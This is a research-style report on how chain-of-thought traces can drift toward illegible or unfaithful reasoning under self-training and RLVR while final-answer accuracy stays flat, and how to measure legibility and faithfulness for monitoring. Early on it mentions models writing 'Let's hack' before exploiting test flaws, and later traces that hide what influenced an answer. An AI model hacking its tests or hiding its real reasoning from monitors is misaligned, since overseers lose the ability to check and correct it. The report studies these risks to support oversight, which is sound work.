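# Drift in chain-of-thought reasoning while final answers stay stable

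## Chains of thought, self-training and the question

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between reading a question and giving its final answer. Researchers also call it a trace, and older papers call it a rationale or a scratchpad. Take a small problem: a school has 10 pencils in stock, receives 4 boxes of 12, and gives 18 pencils away. How many remain? A model can answer "40" at once, or it can first write something like this:

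> 4 × 12 = 48 pencils arrive. 48 + 10 = 58 pencils in all. 58 − 18 = 40 pencils remain.

Writing out steps can help a language model compute an answer. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, uses a limited amount of computation on each, and reads back what it has written before producing the next. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the trace to working memory. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all leading models, can get through a long enough series of dependent steps only by writing some of them down. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of evaluating (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x at x = π. Strong models of the time never got it right when they answered directly. When told to think step by step, a model can factorise, cancel, and find that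 the expression equals 1, so the value of π doesn't matter.

People read traces to check the work and to oversee the model. Anyone who doubts the answer of 40 can look for the error in the three lines of reasoning, which a bare number does not allow. For oversight, a developer can run a monitor, usually another model, over the traces to flag signs of planned misbehavior. This has caught real cases in which models often wrote something like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Korbak and colleagues give two separate grounds for relying on such a monitor: hard tasks require a model to reason in writing, and a model tends to do so even on easy tasks, though that tendency can fade. The pencil problem is easy for any current model, so only the second ground applies to it.

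### Training a model on its own traces

Paying people to write good worked solutions is expensive. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) has the model write them instead. It starts with a large set of problems that have known answers but no worked solutions, plus a handful of worked examples. One round goes as follows.

1. The model reads each problem, with the worked examples in front of it, and writes a trace and an answer.
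2. A program compares the answer with the known one and keeps the trace if they match. This is the answer filter, and it ignores what the trace contains.
3. Where the model failed, it tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt, and writes a trace that leads there. If the trace does arrive at that answer it joins the training set. The hint does not, so the example looks as if the model had found the way unaided.
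4. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce the traces and answers in the training set.
5. The newly trained model writes the traces for the next round, and the loop runs until accuracy levels off.

The second step assumes, as Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge, that traces that lead to right answers are better than traces that lead to wrong ones. This seems to have held on average. Their model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, scored 36.6% on a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge when it reasoned from a few examples, 60.0% after fine-tuning to answer directly, and 72.5% after STaR. Crowdworkers also compared traces on questions the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and were 30% more likely to rank the trace from after training higher.

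But the test has five options per question, so a guess is right about a fifth of the time, however bad the reasoning. The paper's appendix includes correct answers with useless arguments. In one example, the question is what a small dog is probably barking up after a squirrel has run home. The trace states that squirrels are not small dogs and concludes "tree". A filter that checks only the answer keeps this trace. When the researchers sampled with more randomness to get more training data, correct answers after incorrect reasoning became much more common, and on addition problems the traces that the model learned to write "diverge into meaninglessness". Progress on the answers to those problems stalled too, so this is not a case of answers staying stable while reasoning decays, but it does show how much bad reasoning the filter lets through.

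Versions of the loop differ in which model they fine-tune. STaR trains the original base model on the newest traces each round, while other methods continue training the model from the previous round. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) calls these approaches resetting and accumulating, and finds both in wide use. Resetting discards the changed weights, but the changed model has already written the next training set, so any habit it picked up can still pass on through the text. Accumulating also passes the habit on through the weights. Resetting should therefore slow drift in the reasoning, but may not prevent it.

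The loop is also still used in larger training pipelines. Koh and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, two reasoning models whose training included a STaR stage to deal with traces that had become hard to follow, too long or mixed in language.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is similar to this loop but runs online. The model writes several outputs for a problem, and an automatic check rewards those whose final answer is correct. An update then makes the rewarded outputs more likely, and usually the failed ones less likely. The updated model immediately generates the next outputs, whereas STaR collects a whole dataset before training and discards the failures. Zelikman and colleagues derived STaR as an approximation to a standard reinforcement learning update, with the answer filter serving as the reward. Neither method scores the trace. *Native Reasoning Models*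 (2026) notes that the RLVR objective reinforces any trace that yields a correct answer.

Self-distillation trains a model to imitate what it writes when given extra information or instructions, so that it later writes the same way without them. STaR's third step is a small example, since the model writes when given the answer and then learns to produce that text from the question alone.

### Four properties of a trace

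Suppose the answer is right. There are still four separate things to ask about the trace.

Legibility is how well a human or another model can follow a reasoning trace. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) calls earlier definitions inconsistent and adds that a trace can read smoothly while skipping steps that only a strong model could fill in. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses a practical test that cuts a trace off before its answer and has another model guess the answer it was leading to.

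Faithfulness is how closely the trace reflects the process that produced the answer. A model might settle on an answer immediately and then write a justification. Zelikman and colleagues conceded that their training could not rule this out.

A trace as a whole is valid if its steps are correct and lead to the answer, whether or not the model used them. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that RLVR on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, could make traces more locally coherent without making them valid.

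Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a stated property of the model's behaviour from the trace or other evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of property: what influenced an answer, what steps led to it, and features of the output itself, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. So a trace is monitorable only with respect to a particular question. In the pencil example, suppose the observer wants to know whether the model added the stock before it subtracted the gifts.

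Each property can then fail while the other three hold. The third column includes facts about the model that we have to stipulate, because we can't infer them from the text alone.

| What fails | Rewritten trace | What is going on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legibility | "Quad-dozen 48 lumen. Ten sits, 58 sits. Eighteen walk vanish 40." | The model relies on the original three steps, and they are correct, but a reader can hardly tell what the numbers count. The 58 still gives away that the addition came first. |
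| Faithfulness | "12, 24, 36, 48 pencils arrive. 48 + 10 = 58. 58 − 18 = 40." | The counting in twelves is decoration. The model recalled 4 × 12 = 48 and would have gone on from 48 whatever numbers stood before it. |
| Validity | "4 × 12 = 46. 46 + 10 = 58. 58 − 18 = 40." | The model worked through these lines as they stand. Two slips cancel out. |
| Monitorability | "4 × 12 = 48 pencils arrive. With the 10 in stock and minus the 18 gifts, 40 remain." | Everything here is readable, correct and used. The observer still cannot tell whether the running total passed through 58 or through 30. |

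All four traces end in 40, so an answer filter keeps them all. Cancelling errors like those in the validity row also occur in practice. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) shows a trace that contains 9 × 5 = 50 and still reaches the correct final answer, 45.

A careful reader with a calculator can find a validity failure. Faithfulness is harder to check, because the trace that counts in twelves would be faithful if the model did count in twelves, and only an experiment on the model can show whether it did.

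The monitorability example concerns the order in which a model adds and subtracts, which nobody cares about, but the same problem matters when an observer wants to know, say, what influenced a diagnosis. On a hard medical task, Bürger and colleagues looked at correct answers that the model could not have reached without writing a trace. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these answers, and the traces almost never mentioned it. One could fairly call those traces unfaithful as well.

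Outside toy examples, the failures often occur together like this. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) even treats legibility as one component of monitorability, along with coverage, which is roughly whether the trace contains the reasoning a reader would need. The distinctions still matter because a measure of one property can miss a failure in another. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that a model can write steps that are easy to check but have no causal link to its answer, or can depend heavily on steps too vague to check.

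### When the answers stop moving

Self-training with an answer filter tends to raise accuracy for a few rounds, and then accuracy levels off. Training can continue after that, with the model still learning from traces it wrote. The question is whether the reasoning keeps changing once the answers have stopped changing from round to round. If it does, the change is called reasoning drift, which is a shift in the traces, or in how they relate to the answers, while accuracy holds or rises.

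Average accuracy can stay flat while a model starts solving some problems and stops solving others, and some of these changes are noise. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained model twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, taking its single most likely answer each time. The second run lost 9 problems and gained 6, with no training in between. When they instead estimated success rates from 128 samples per problem, nearly all of these changes disappeared and the effects of training became clear. Three rounds of training turned between 88 and 106 of 1,163 borderline problems from solved to unsolved, compared with 8 for an untrained copy. Strictly, answers are stable when the success rate on each problem moves no more than it would for an untrained model. Studies of traces mostly report average accuracy, which is a looser standard.

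Few direct tests cover several rounds. The closest is Zhang's experiment, which put a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model through five rounds of self-training on GSM8K, each continuing from the last. When the filter checked only final answers, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 86.2% by the second round and then stayed within half a point of that. An automatic checker recomputed the arithmetic in each trace and looked for contradictory or impossible quantities. About 34% of the first-round traces with correct answers failed this check, and the share that passed stayed flat or drifted down over the later rounds.

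The details suggest that the soundness of the reasoning levelled off more than it collapsed. The share of correct-answer traces that failed the arithmetic check was 15.9% in the first round and 15.3% in the fifth. The traces did keep changing, mostly by becoming more alike. Between the second and fifth rounds, accuracy stayed flat while a score for overlap in wording among solutions to the same problem rose from 0.34 to 0.41. These results come from one small model on easy problems, and the checker misses arithmetic that the model spells out in words.

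Other multi-round studies bear on the question only indirectly, and their results are mixed. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) ran a STaR loop in which the model writes programs. The number of distinct working programs per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05, which shows that the solutions became more varied but does not measure the quality of the reasoning behind them. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a model over several rounds to judge other models' outputs about images. In a blind manual check of 20 examples, reasoning from later rounds was better in 55% of cases and reasoning from early rounds in 10%.

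Evidence from RLVR therefore has to substitute for many tests that have not yet been run on multi-round self-training. There is much more evidence on RLVR, and using it is reasonable up to a point because RLVR also trains a model on its own traces and scores only the answer. Yu and colleagues, for instance, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 reasoning tasks. On 19 of them the answer came to depend less on the trace, and on 17 the trace alone became a poorer guide to the answer.

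The two settings still differ in ways that could matter. RLVR usually pushes a model away from its failures as well as towards its successes, has no separate rounds, and never restarts from the base model. Accuracy also tends to climb throughout an RLVR run, so these experiments more often show reasoning changing while answers improve than while answers stay stable.

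## Why checking answers leaves the reasoning free to change

A little probability theory shows why an answer check lets traces drift, and gives a rough idea of how fast they could drift and what would have to push them towards text people can't read.

### Many sets of traces, the same answers

A model samples its text, so one question can lead to many different traces, and one trace can lead to more than one answer. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, write the probability of an answer as a sum over traces:

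p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x,z)

Here x is the question, z is a trace and y is an answer. The first factor on the right is how often the model writes trace z, and the second is how often it then gives answer y. The trace is a latent variable, meaning it does not appear in the training data.

An answer check measures only accuracy, the left-hand side of the equation, and many different mixes of traces on the right-hand side give the same accuracy. Suppose there are three ways to write out the pencil problem, and they lead to the correct answer, 40, in 95%, 90% and 85% of cases. A model that always uses the second way is right 90% of the time. A model that uses the first and third equally often is also right 90% of the time, though the two models have no trace in common. More generally, if there are K possible traces with different success rates, their probabilities must satisfy two equations: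 they add up to one, and they give the fixed accuracy. That leaves K − 2 independent directions in which the probabilities can change without affecting accuracy. For traces of a few hundred tokens, K is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### What one filtered round does to the traces

The derivation below follows a single question through self-training with an answer filter. The derivation, the worked example and the other calculations without a named source are this report's own.

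Let qₜ(z) be the share of trace z in what the model writes in round t, and let s(z) be its success rate, the chance that the correct answer follows it. Assume for now that s(z) stays the same from round to round, and that fine-tuning reproduces the training set exactly. The filter keeps a fraction s(z) of the copies of trace z. Over all traces it keeps a fraction equal to the accuracy, Aₜ = Σ_z qₜ(z) · s(z). The share of trace z in the next round is therefore

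qₜ₊₁(z) = qₜ(z) · s(z) / Aₜ

A trace's share grows if it succeeds more often than average and shrinks if it succeeds less often. Its content affects its share only through its success rate. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) gives the same update for models that train on their own programs, with the chance of passing any kind of review in place of s(z).

The update also shows what happens to accuracy:

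Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ + Varₜ(s) / Aₜ

where Varₜ(s) is the variance of the success rates among the traces the model currently writes. Accuracy never falls in this simplified setting, and it stops rising only when the variance reaches zero, which happens when all surviving traces succeed equally often. The filter then removes the same fraction of each. Whatever mix of readable and unreadable traces has survived will persist, and only sampling noise can change it.

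In a real training set, easy questions contribute more kept traces than hard ones. Phan and colleagues interpret STaR as a biased version of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for latent variables, and find that it gives hard questions too little weight when the model fails on them even with the hint. This imbalance weakens the filter further, because nearly every trace on an easy question reaches the correct answer and the filter hardly distinguishes between them.

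Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested something close to the assumption that success rates stay fixed during RLVR. They sorted traces into patterns, such as how many lines a model uses for a long sum or whether it verifies each step, and counted how often the model used each pattern before and after training. They also had the model continue the same partial traces before and after training, and measured how often it succeeded. Training shifted the model towards patterns with high success rates, while the success rate of a given pattern often barely changed. This was clearest on a puzzle that asks for a target number by adding and subtracting given ones. The results support the assumption only roughly, because the patterns are much coarser than individual traces and another language model defined them on most tasks.

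### A readable trace against a shorthand

Suppose 99% of a model's traces are readable and lead to the right answer 90% of the time. The other 1% are in a shorthand that outsiders can't follow, and they lead to the right answer 95% of the time. Each round multiplies the ratio of shorthand to readable traces by 95/90, or about 1.056. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so the two styles become equally common after ln 99 / ln(95/90) ≈ 85 rounds.

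| Round | Share of shorthand | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 90.05% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 90.07% |
| 20 | 2.9% | 90.14% |
| 40 | 8.1% | 90.40% |
| 60 | 20.6% | 91.03% |
| 85 | 50.0% | 92.50% |
| 120 | 86.9% | 94.35% |

By round 85, half the reasoning has become unreadable, while accuracy has risen by less than two and a half points. On a test of 200 problems, the standard error is about two points, so someone who watched only the score could easily miss that anything had changed.

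In the table, the shorthand rises only from 1% to 1.3% in five rounds, which is about when published self-training loops often stop. With an advantage this small, an answer filter alone spreads the shorthand slowly. RLVR applies many more updates, but each one is smaller, so an RLVR update can't be counted as one round.

A second filter can make the shift much faster. Suppose the developer also sets a length limit that discards half of the readable traces but none of the shorthand. The ratio of shorthand to readable traces now grows by a factor of 0.95/0.45, or about 2.1, per round, and the shorthand's share reaches 47% after six rounds and 65% after seven. The shorthand doesn't even need to be more accurate for this to happen. If both styles succeeded 90% of the time, the length limit would double the ratio each round, and the shorthand would still pass 50% in the seventh round, with no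 change in accuracy.

In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Gelberg and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model over five generations on its own valid solutions to planning puzzles. When a task had several valid traces, they kept the one with the shortest plan and broke ties by choosing the one with the fewest reasoning tokens. The average number of reasoning tokens did not change significantly over the generations, which counts against the idea that any preference for brevity quickly shortens the reasoning. But the preference was much weaker than in the worked example, since reasoning length only broke ties between a few candidates. Later generations also solved tasks that needed longer plans, which may have offset some shortening.

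### When the two styles succeed equally often

If the shorthand and the readable traces have the same success rate and no second filter applies, the expected share of shorthand stays at 1% in every round, but the actual share drifts because each round trains on a finite sample. If one round happens to contain 1.2% shorthand, the next round starts from 1.2%, and nothing pushes the share back towards 1%.

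Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, analyzes the long-run behavior of a model that retrains only on its own samples and fits them exactly. Each quantity he tracks is a martingale, meaning its expected value in the next round equals its current value, and he proves that the process must end with all the probability on a single, randomly determined output. An answer filter doesn't affect the relative shares of traces that succeed equally often, so the same argument applies to them. The shorthand's share must therefore end at either 0% or 100%. Because its expected share stays at 1%, it has a 1% chance of reaching 100% and otherwise disappears.

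The 1% applies to one particular shorthand. If a model has thirty unusual ways of writing, each with a 1% share, the chance that one of them takes over is 30%. But the random changes get smaller as the number of kept traces per round grows, so with a large training set a takeover could take far longer than anyone would run the loop. Borkar also shows that with a steady supply of fresh outside data, however small, the shares still fluctuate but their long-run average returns to that of the outside source.

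RLVR has a similar neutral case, at least in theory. Much RLVR research uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several outputs for a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that with error-free rewards GRPO behaves like selection in evolutionary biology, where types with above-average fitness increase their share of the population. The replicator equation, the simplest form of these dynamics, preserves the ratio between two equally successful traces, as the filtered round does.

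Ordinary gradient training does not preserve these ratios. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that this is because a network produces its probabilities through a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities. The update to a trace's score is proportional to the trace's current probability, so the scores of common traces change faster than those of rare ones. As long as the model still makes mistakes, the more common of two equally successful traces keeps becoming more likely relative to the other.

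*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) predicts that GRPO is neutral among correct traces and that noise from finite batches eventually leaves only a few of them. For STaR, it predicts that the correct trace that starts out most common drives out the others. This contradicts the neutral result derived above because the paper's model gives a correct trace a higher score the larger its share of all correct traces, whereas exact refitting reproduces the shares in the training set. Fine-tuning aims to reproduce those shares, which favours the neutral result if each round trains to convergence, but real rounds may stop earlier.

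If Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar are right about STaR, self-training preserves whatever style is most common at the start, which for most models is readable text. A rare shorthand with no advantage would be certain to die out, instead of having a 99% chance of doing so. But if a shorthand had become the most common style for some other reason, it would be just as hard to replace.

Chen and colleagues find another obstacle for rare traces in RLVR. If a more common pattern also beats the average, it grows first and delays the growth of the best pattern. This delay can increase faster than exponentially with how rare the best pattern is at the start. A useful shorthand that starts out very rare might therefore never spread within a normal training run.

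Experiments show that reasoning becomes less varied during RLVR. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) clustered the reasoning structures that models produced for 50 training prompts at different stages of training. Most prompts ended up with two to four stable clusters. This result fits selection and random drift about equally well, and it does not show whether the surviving structures are easier or harder to read than the lost ones.

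### Training also changes the step from trace to answer

So far s(z) has stayed fixed, but fine-tuning changes it too. Every kept example is a trace followed by the correct answer, and training on it raises both factors in the sum, the chance of writing that trace and the chance of giving the correct answer after it.

A muddled trace might lead to the right answer 30% of the time, and a sound one 90% of the time. The filter discards the samples with wrong answers, so in the training set both traces always end in the correct answer. A model that fitted these data perfectly would give the correct answer with certainty after either trace, so the choice of trace would no longer influence the answer. In the formula, p(z|x) no longer matters once p(y|x,z) is the same for every z.

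On the training questions, the filter selects against faithful reasoning because it rewards a model for answering correctly no matter what reasoning it has just written. Once the model has absorbed the answers, all traces succeed equally often, so the filter also stops selecting for good reasoning on those questions. The model can't use these absorbed answers on new questions, so the trace may still affect its answers there as much as before.

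Phan and colleagues exclude this effect by assumption. They treat the answer as a fixed function of the trace, as when the trace ends with "The answer is (a)", so training has no separate answer step to change. That is reasonable if the closing line counts as part of the trace, but the same weakening can then happen inside the trace if the model learns to write the right closing line regardless of what came before it.

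Evidence from RLVR is mixed on how strong the effect is in practice. Chen and colleagues found stable success rates, which suggests that the effect is often small. They think a model learns which pattern to use much more easily than it learns to get better answers from a given pattern. Yu and colleagues found weaker dependence on the trace on many tasks, as one would expect if the effect were substantial, though other mechanisms could also produce this result.

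### How far the language can drift

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, by Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller (October 2026), contains three theorems about the limits of drift. They rest on this measure:

LD(π) = Eₓ[ KL( H(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) ) ]

Here π is the model, H(·|x) is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write for question x, and Eₓ averages over questions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of a text's probability under H divided by its probability under π, averaged over texts drawn from H. It is zero if the model writes exactly as people do. Nobody can calculate H in practice, but the proofs only require that it exists.

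In the worked example, suppose people would also use the readable style and the shorthand in a ratio of 99 to 1. The drift in the traces then starts at 0. It reaches 0.64 when the two styles are equally common and 4.5 when readable traces fall to 1%, and it grows without limit as their share approaches zero.

Because of the direction of the comparison, the measure becomes large whenever a model stops writing something that people might write, even if everything it does write is normal. A model that always produced the same clear, correct solution would have infinite drift. So the measure reflects lost variety as well as strange language, and a high value does not by itself mean that the traces are hard to read.

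**RLVR allows unlimited drift (Theorem 1).** Sullivan and Koller model an RLVR run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. They prove that, for every starting model and every task, such sequences can drift by any amount. For each question, they take the trace that people would be least likely to write, put the best answer after it, and mix a growing share of this output into the starting model. Reward doesn't fall, because the answers are at least as good as before, but drift goes to infinity.

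The proof does not include a training algorithm, so a jump from an ordinary model straight to an absurd one counts as a valid run as long as the reward does not fall. Theorem 1 therefore shows that the RLVR objective allows drift, but not how likely it is. Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR creates a setting in which drift can arise but does not cause it on its own.

Sullivan and Koller also cite a reason to expect little drift. A finding by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), called RL's Razor, is that reinforcement learning tends to solve a task in a way that stays close to the starting model. A model that starts with readable traces should then mostly keep them. Sullivan and Koller hypothesise that drift depends on whether the starting model can already solve the task. If it sometimes can, training can make the successful behaviour more frequent without changing the language. If the task is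 new to the model, training has to find new behaviour, and the language changes as a side effect. Their experiments with three small models are consistent with this. If the hypothesis is right, Theorem 1 matters most for the hardest tasks, which are also the ones where people most want to read the reasoning.

**Theorem 2** covers supervised fine-tuning, where the model must fit a fixed dataset at least as well at each step as at the one before. If that dataset gives some probability to everything people might write, the model can't reduce the probability of any such text to nearly zero without fitting the data worse. Drift therefore stays below a finite bound. The bound can still be large, because it grows with the largest ratio between how likely people are to write a text and how likely the dataset is to contain it, and that ratio can be enormous for long texts.

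The ceiling doesn't apply to self-training, even though self-training uses supervised fine-tuning, for two reasons. First, the theorem requires one fixed dataset, but in self-training each round's data come from the previous model. Each round may have its own ceiling, but the ceilings can keep rising. In the worked example, each round makes only a small change, but once the shorthand dominates, drift grows by about 0.05 per round without end. Second, the theorem assumes that every possible answer has a nonzero probability in the dataset, but an answer filter removes all the wrong ones. Because people sometimes write wrong answers, the ratio in the bound becomes infinite after a single filtered round.

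Theorem 1 covers filtered self-training. Corrêa and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on valid traces moves a model in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with the filter as its reward. Accuracy never falls in the filtered rounds derived above, so those rounds meet Sullivan and Koller's definition of an RLVR run.

Including a fixed portion of human-written data in every round would again put an upper limit on drift. If that portion is 10% and the model fits the mixture exactly, every human text keeps at least a tenth of its normal probability, so drift can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.3.

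By Theorem 3, for any cap on drift, a looser cap allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller read this as a sign that developers can't keep reasoning traces monitorable without giving up performance. The proof relies on the model with the highest possible reward always giving the best answer. People sometimes give other answers, so this model's drift is infinite.

Drift can increase without any change in the reasoning. Suppose people reach the right answer after 90% of their traces, and a model writes exactly the same traces but gets 99% right. Its drift is 0.14, rising to 0.37 if it gets 99.9% right and to infinity at 100%. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that sharper answers alone can account for all the drift in Theorem 3. They also say they haven't established how much drift a useful gain in reward requires, and that for some tasks it is probably very little.

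Sullivan and Koller's reply concerns tasks that people usually fail. On such a task, people would mostly write a wrong trace followed by a wrong answer. If a model keeps writing those traces but now gives right answers, the words in the trace have changed meaning, and they count this as drift in the language too. The reply holds for a model that improves its answers without changing its traces. It doesn't show that the traces have to become unreadable, because the model could also switch to correct traces that people rarely produce but can easily follow. For example, most people who multiply two ten-digit numbers by hand will make a mistake, so a flawless worked multiplication is rare in human writing, but anyone who knows the method can still check it line by line. Theorem 3 therefore gives good reason to expect unusual traces on hard tasks, but much weaker reason to expect illegible ones.

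### When the answers stay stable at all

Self-training can lower a model's accuracy. Song and colleagues trained four code models for five rounds on their own unfiltered programs. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with thorough tests, Qwen2.5-Coder's pass rate fell from 37.2% to 4.3%. Code Llama held up best, but its pass rate still fell from 28.7% to 13.4%.

The derivation above would not predict this. Without a filter, every output survives, so shares and accuracy should stay the same on average. The collapse must come from something the derivation leaves out, most likely refitting errors that build up from round to round.

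Filters that ignored correctness did not stop models from getting worse. When Song and colleagues kept only programs that compiled, about 90% of the programs in Qwen2.5-Coder's fifth training set ran, compared with 33% without a filter, but the model still ended at 9.8% on HumanEval+. They also had models score their own programs and kept the top quarter. This gave the best final HumanEval+ result for three of the four models, but all of them finished far below where they had started. In the clearest failure, a model gave its programs higher scores as they got worse. Song and colleagues prove that a filter has no effect on training if it accepts all of the model's likely outputs at the same rate. This is another form of the fixed point from the derivation.

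Loops that check the solution itself can do much better. Corrêa and colleagues had a program verify every plan and trained only on the valid ones. Over five generations, the number of solved tasks rose by 196% in a block-stacking domain, 401% in a planetary-rover domain and 196% in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, with most of the gain in the first three generations. The comparison with the code models is imperfect because Corrêa and colleagues also kept valid traces from all earlier generations in the training set, which would slow any decay. Still, the contrast suggests that answers stay good when the filter checks whether they achieve what they have to. These are also the loops in which reasoning drift, as opposed to general decline, can occur.

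An answer check removes fewer unsound traces when guesses are often right. Suppose half of a model's traces contain sound reasoning that always gives the right answer, and the other half end in a guess. If the answer is an open-ended number that a guess gets right 1% of the time, only about 1% of the traces that pass the check are unsound. With five options, 17% are unsound, and with a true-or-false question, 33% are.

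Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*. They used PrOntoQA, a test made of logic puzzles that each list some made-up rules and ask whether a statement is true or false. They trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model with two rounds of STaR on 200 of these puzzles, and it made no meaningful progress. If success rates were fixed, two rounds should have helped. In the example above, they would cut the unsound share from 50% to 20% and raise accuracy from 75% to 90%. Poesia and colleagues attribute the failure to training on incorrect reasoning that doesn't carry over to new problems. The example can't represent this effect because it holds success rates fixed.

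They then connected the model to a theorem prover that allowed only valid inferences whenever the model made a formal step. One round of training on every solution with a correct answer from this set-up raised accuracy from 72% to 80%, but some of those solutions still ended in a guess after a few valid steps. When they trained only on solutions that the prover had certified, accuracy reached as high as 86%.

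Uncertified traces still had some value as training data. In a separate experiment, Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions to logic puzzles and tested it on ReClor, a set of reading and logic questions from standardised exams. The original model scored 52.5%. It scored 58.3% after training on ordinary correct solutions and 65% after training on solutions written with the theorem prover.

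## How to measure a change in reasoning when answers do not change

An accuracy curve plots how often a model's final answers match an answer key, so it stays flat when the model moves from readable traces to a shorthand that gets just as many answers right. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) describe another change that accuracy can hide. A model that has seen three grade-school word problems may have to work out the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand may just complete a familiar pattern. Many rounds of self-training on one set of problems make that familiarity likely. Nwadike and colleagues argue that researchers should directly evaluate whether traces are faithful and valid.

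To follow drift, a researcher can save the model after each round of training, have every saved copy answer the same questions, and run the same tests on the traces. Wrong answers often come with confused reasoning, so a test that includes their traces partly measures ability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* therefore scores only traces that end in correct answers, and only on hard questions, because the model may not have needed the trace on an easy one. When comparing training methods in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller also picked saved copies with nearly equal accuracy, so that a difference in legibility could not simply reflect a difference in skill.

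### Legibility

The simplest legibility test is to have a capable language model score the trace against a rubric. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* uses a scale from 0 (gibberish, or a different language from the question) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). The judge scores coverage separately and ignores whether the reasoning is correct, so a readable trace full of dead ends can still get a 4.

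The researchers tested the judge by damaging good traces. Encoding the text, rewriting it in an invented language or replacing words with nonsense cut legibility scores to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. Deleting paragraphs lowered coverage but often left legibility high. The judge therefore detects severe damage, but it may miss a slow decline because normal traces score so near the maximum. Five reasoning models from 2025 averaged between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility. A smaller judge gave similar results, but both judges were Gemini models and could miss the same problems.

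*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that developers publish a rubric score of this kind. An earlier version of the proposal instead used the share of tokens that count as human language. That measure would miss the pencil shorthand from the start of this report ("Eighteen walk vanish 40"), because every word in it is English.

The partial-trace test has readers guess the final answer from part of a trace instead of asking for their opinion. Sullivan and Koller cut each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and gave each piece to three small models without the question. Withholding the question prevents a reader from ignoring the trace and solving the problem itself. The 0% piece is empty and serves as a control. A guess counts as a hit if it matches the author model's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

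A high hit rate means that outsiders can tell where the reasoning is going. A low one is harder to interpret, because a clear trace can also score badly. After 60% of the original pencil trace, the reader knows there are 58 pencils but can't know that the school will give 18 away, so it will probably guess 58. A trace that refers to "the boxes" without repeating the numbers also scores badly, although anyone with the question in hand could follow it. A high score can be misleading too. A trace that gives "40" in its first line scores very well, but the steps that follow may be a justification written after the fact.

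Sullivan and Koller also used copies of the author model from other training runs as readers in the test. If these copies can guess each other's answers while outside readers fail, the runs have drifted in the same direction. If the copies fail too, each run has drifted in a different direction.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tests whether weaker models can use a stronger model's reasoning trace. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission puzzles. Two weak models, with 3.8 billion and 1 billion parameters, received increasingly long opening segments of each trace and had to finish the task. The main score, first-order transfer utility, is their average accuracy across all segment lengths.

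GPT-OSS-120B solved 81% of problems, the most of the 12 models that wrote traces, but its traces ranked 11th on transfer. OpenReasoning-32B solved 58% and ranked second on transfer. Accuracy and transfer had a weak negative relationship (rank correlation −0.39), and Kimi-K2-Thinking did well on both. Longer traces tended to transfer better, but the transfer ranking stayed similar after the researchers controlled for length, and also when they excluded trace beginnings that already contained the answer.

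They then had weak models judge whether whole traces were correct. On mathematics, the higher a model's transfer score, the more often the main monitor was right when it flagged one of that model's traces as wrong, with rank correlations of about 0.9. On the science questions, there was no positive relationship after controlling for length, probably because small models lack the necessary facts. These results compare different models, so using transfer to follow one model through self-training is an extrapolation. A fall in the score could also simply mean that the traces got shorter.

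### Faithfulness: editing the trace

Legibility tests require only a text and a reader, but most faithfulness tests require access to the model that wrote the text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several tests that involve editing a trace and checking whether the answer changes. They ran these tests on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight multiple-choice tasks.

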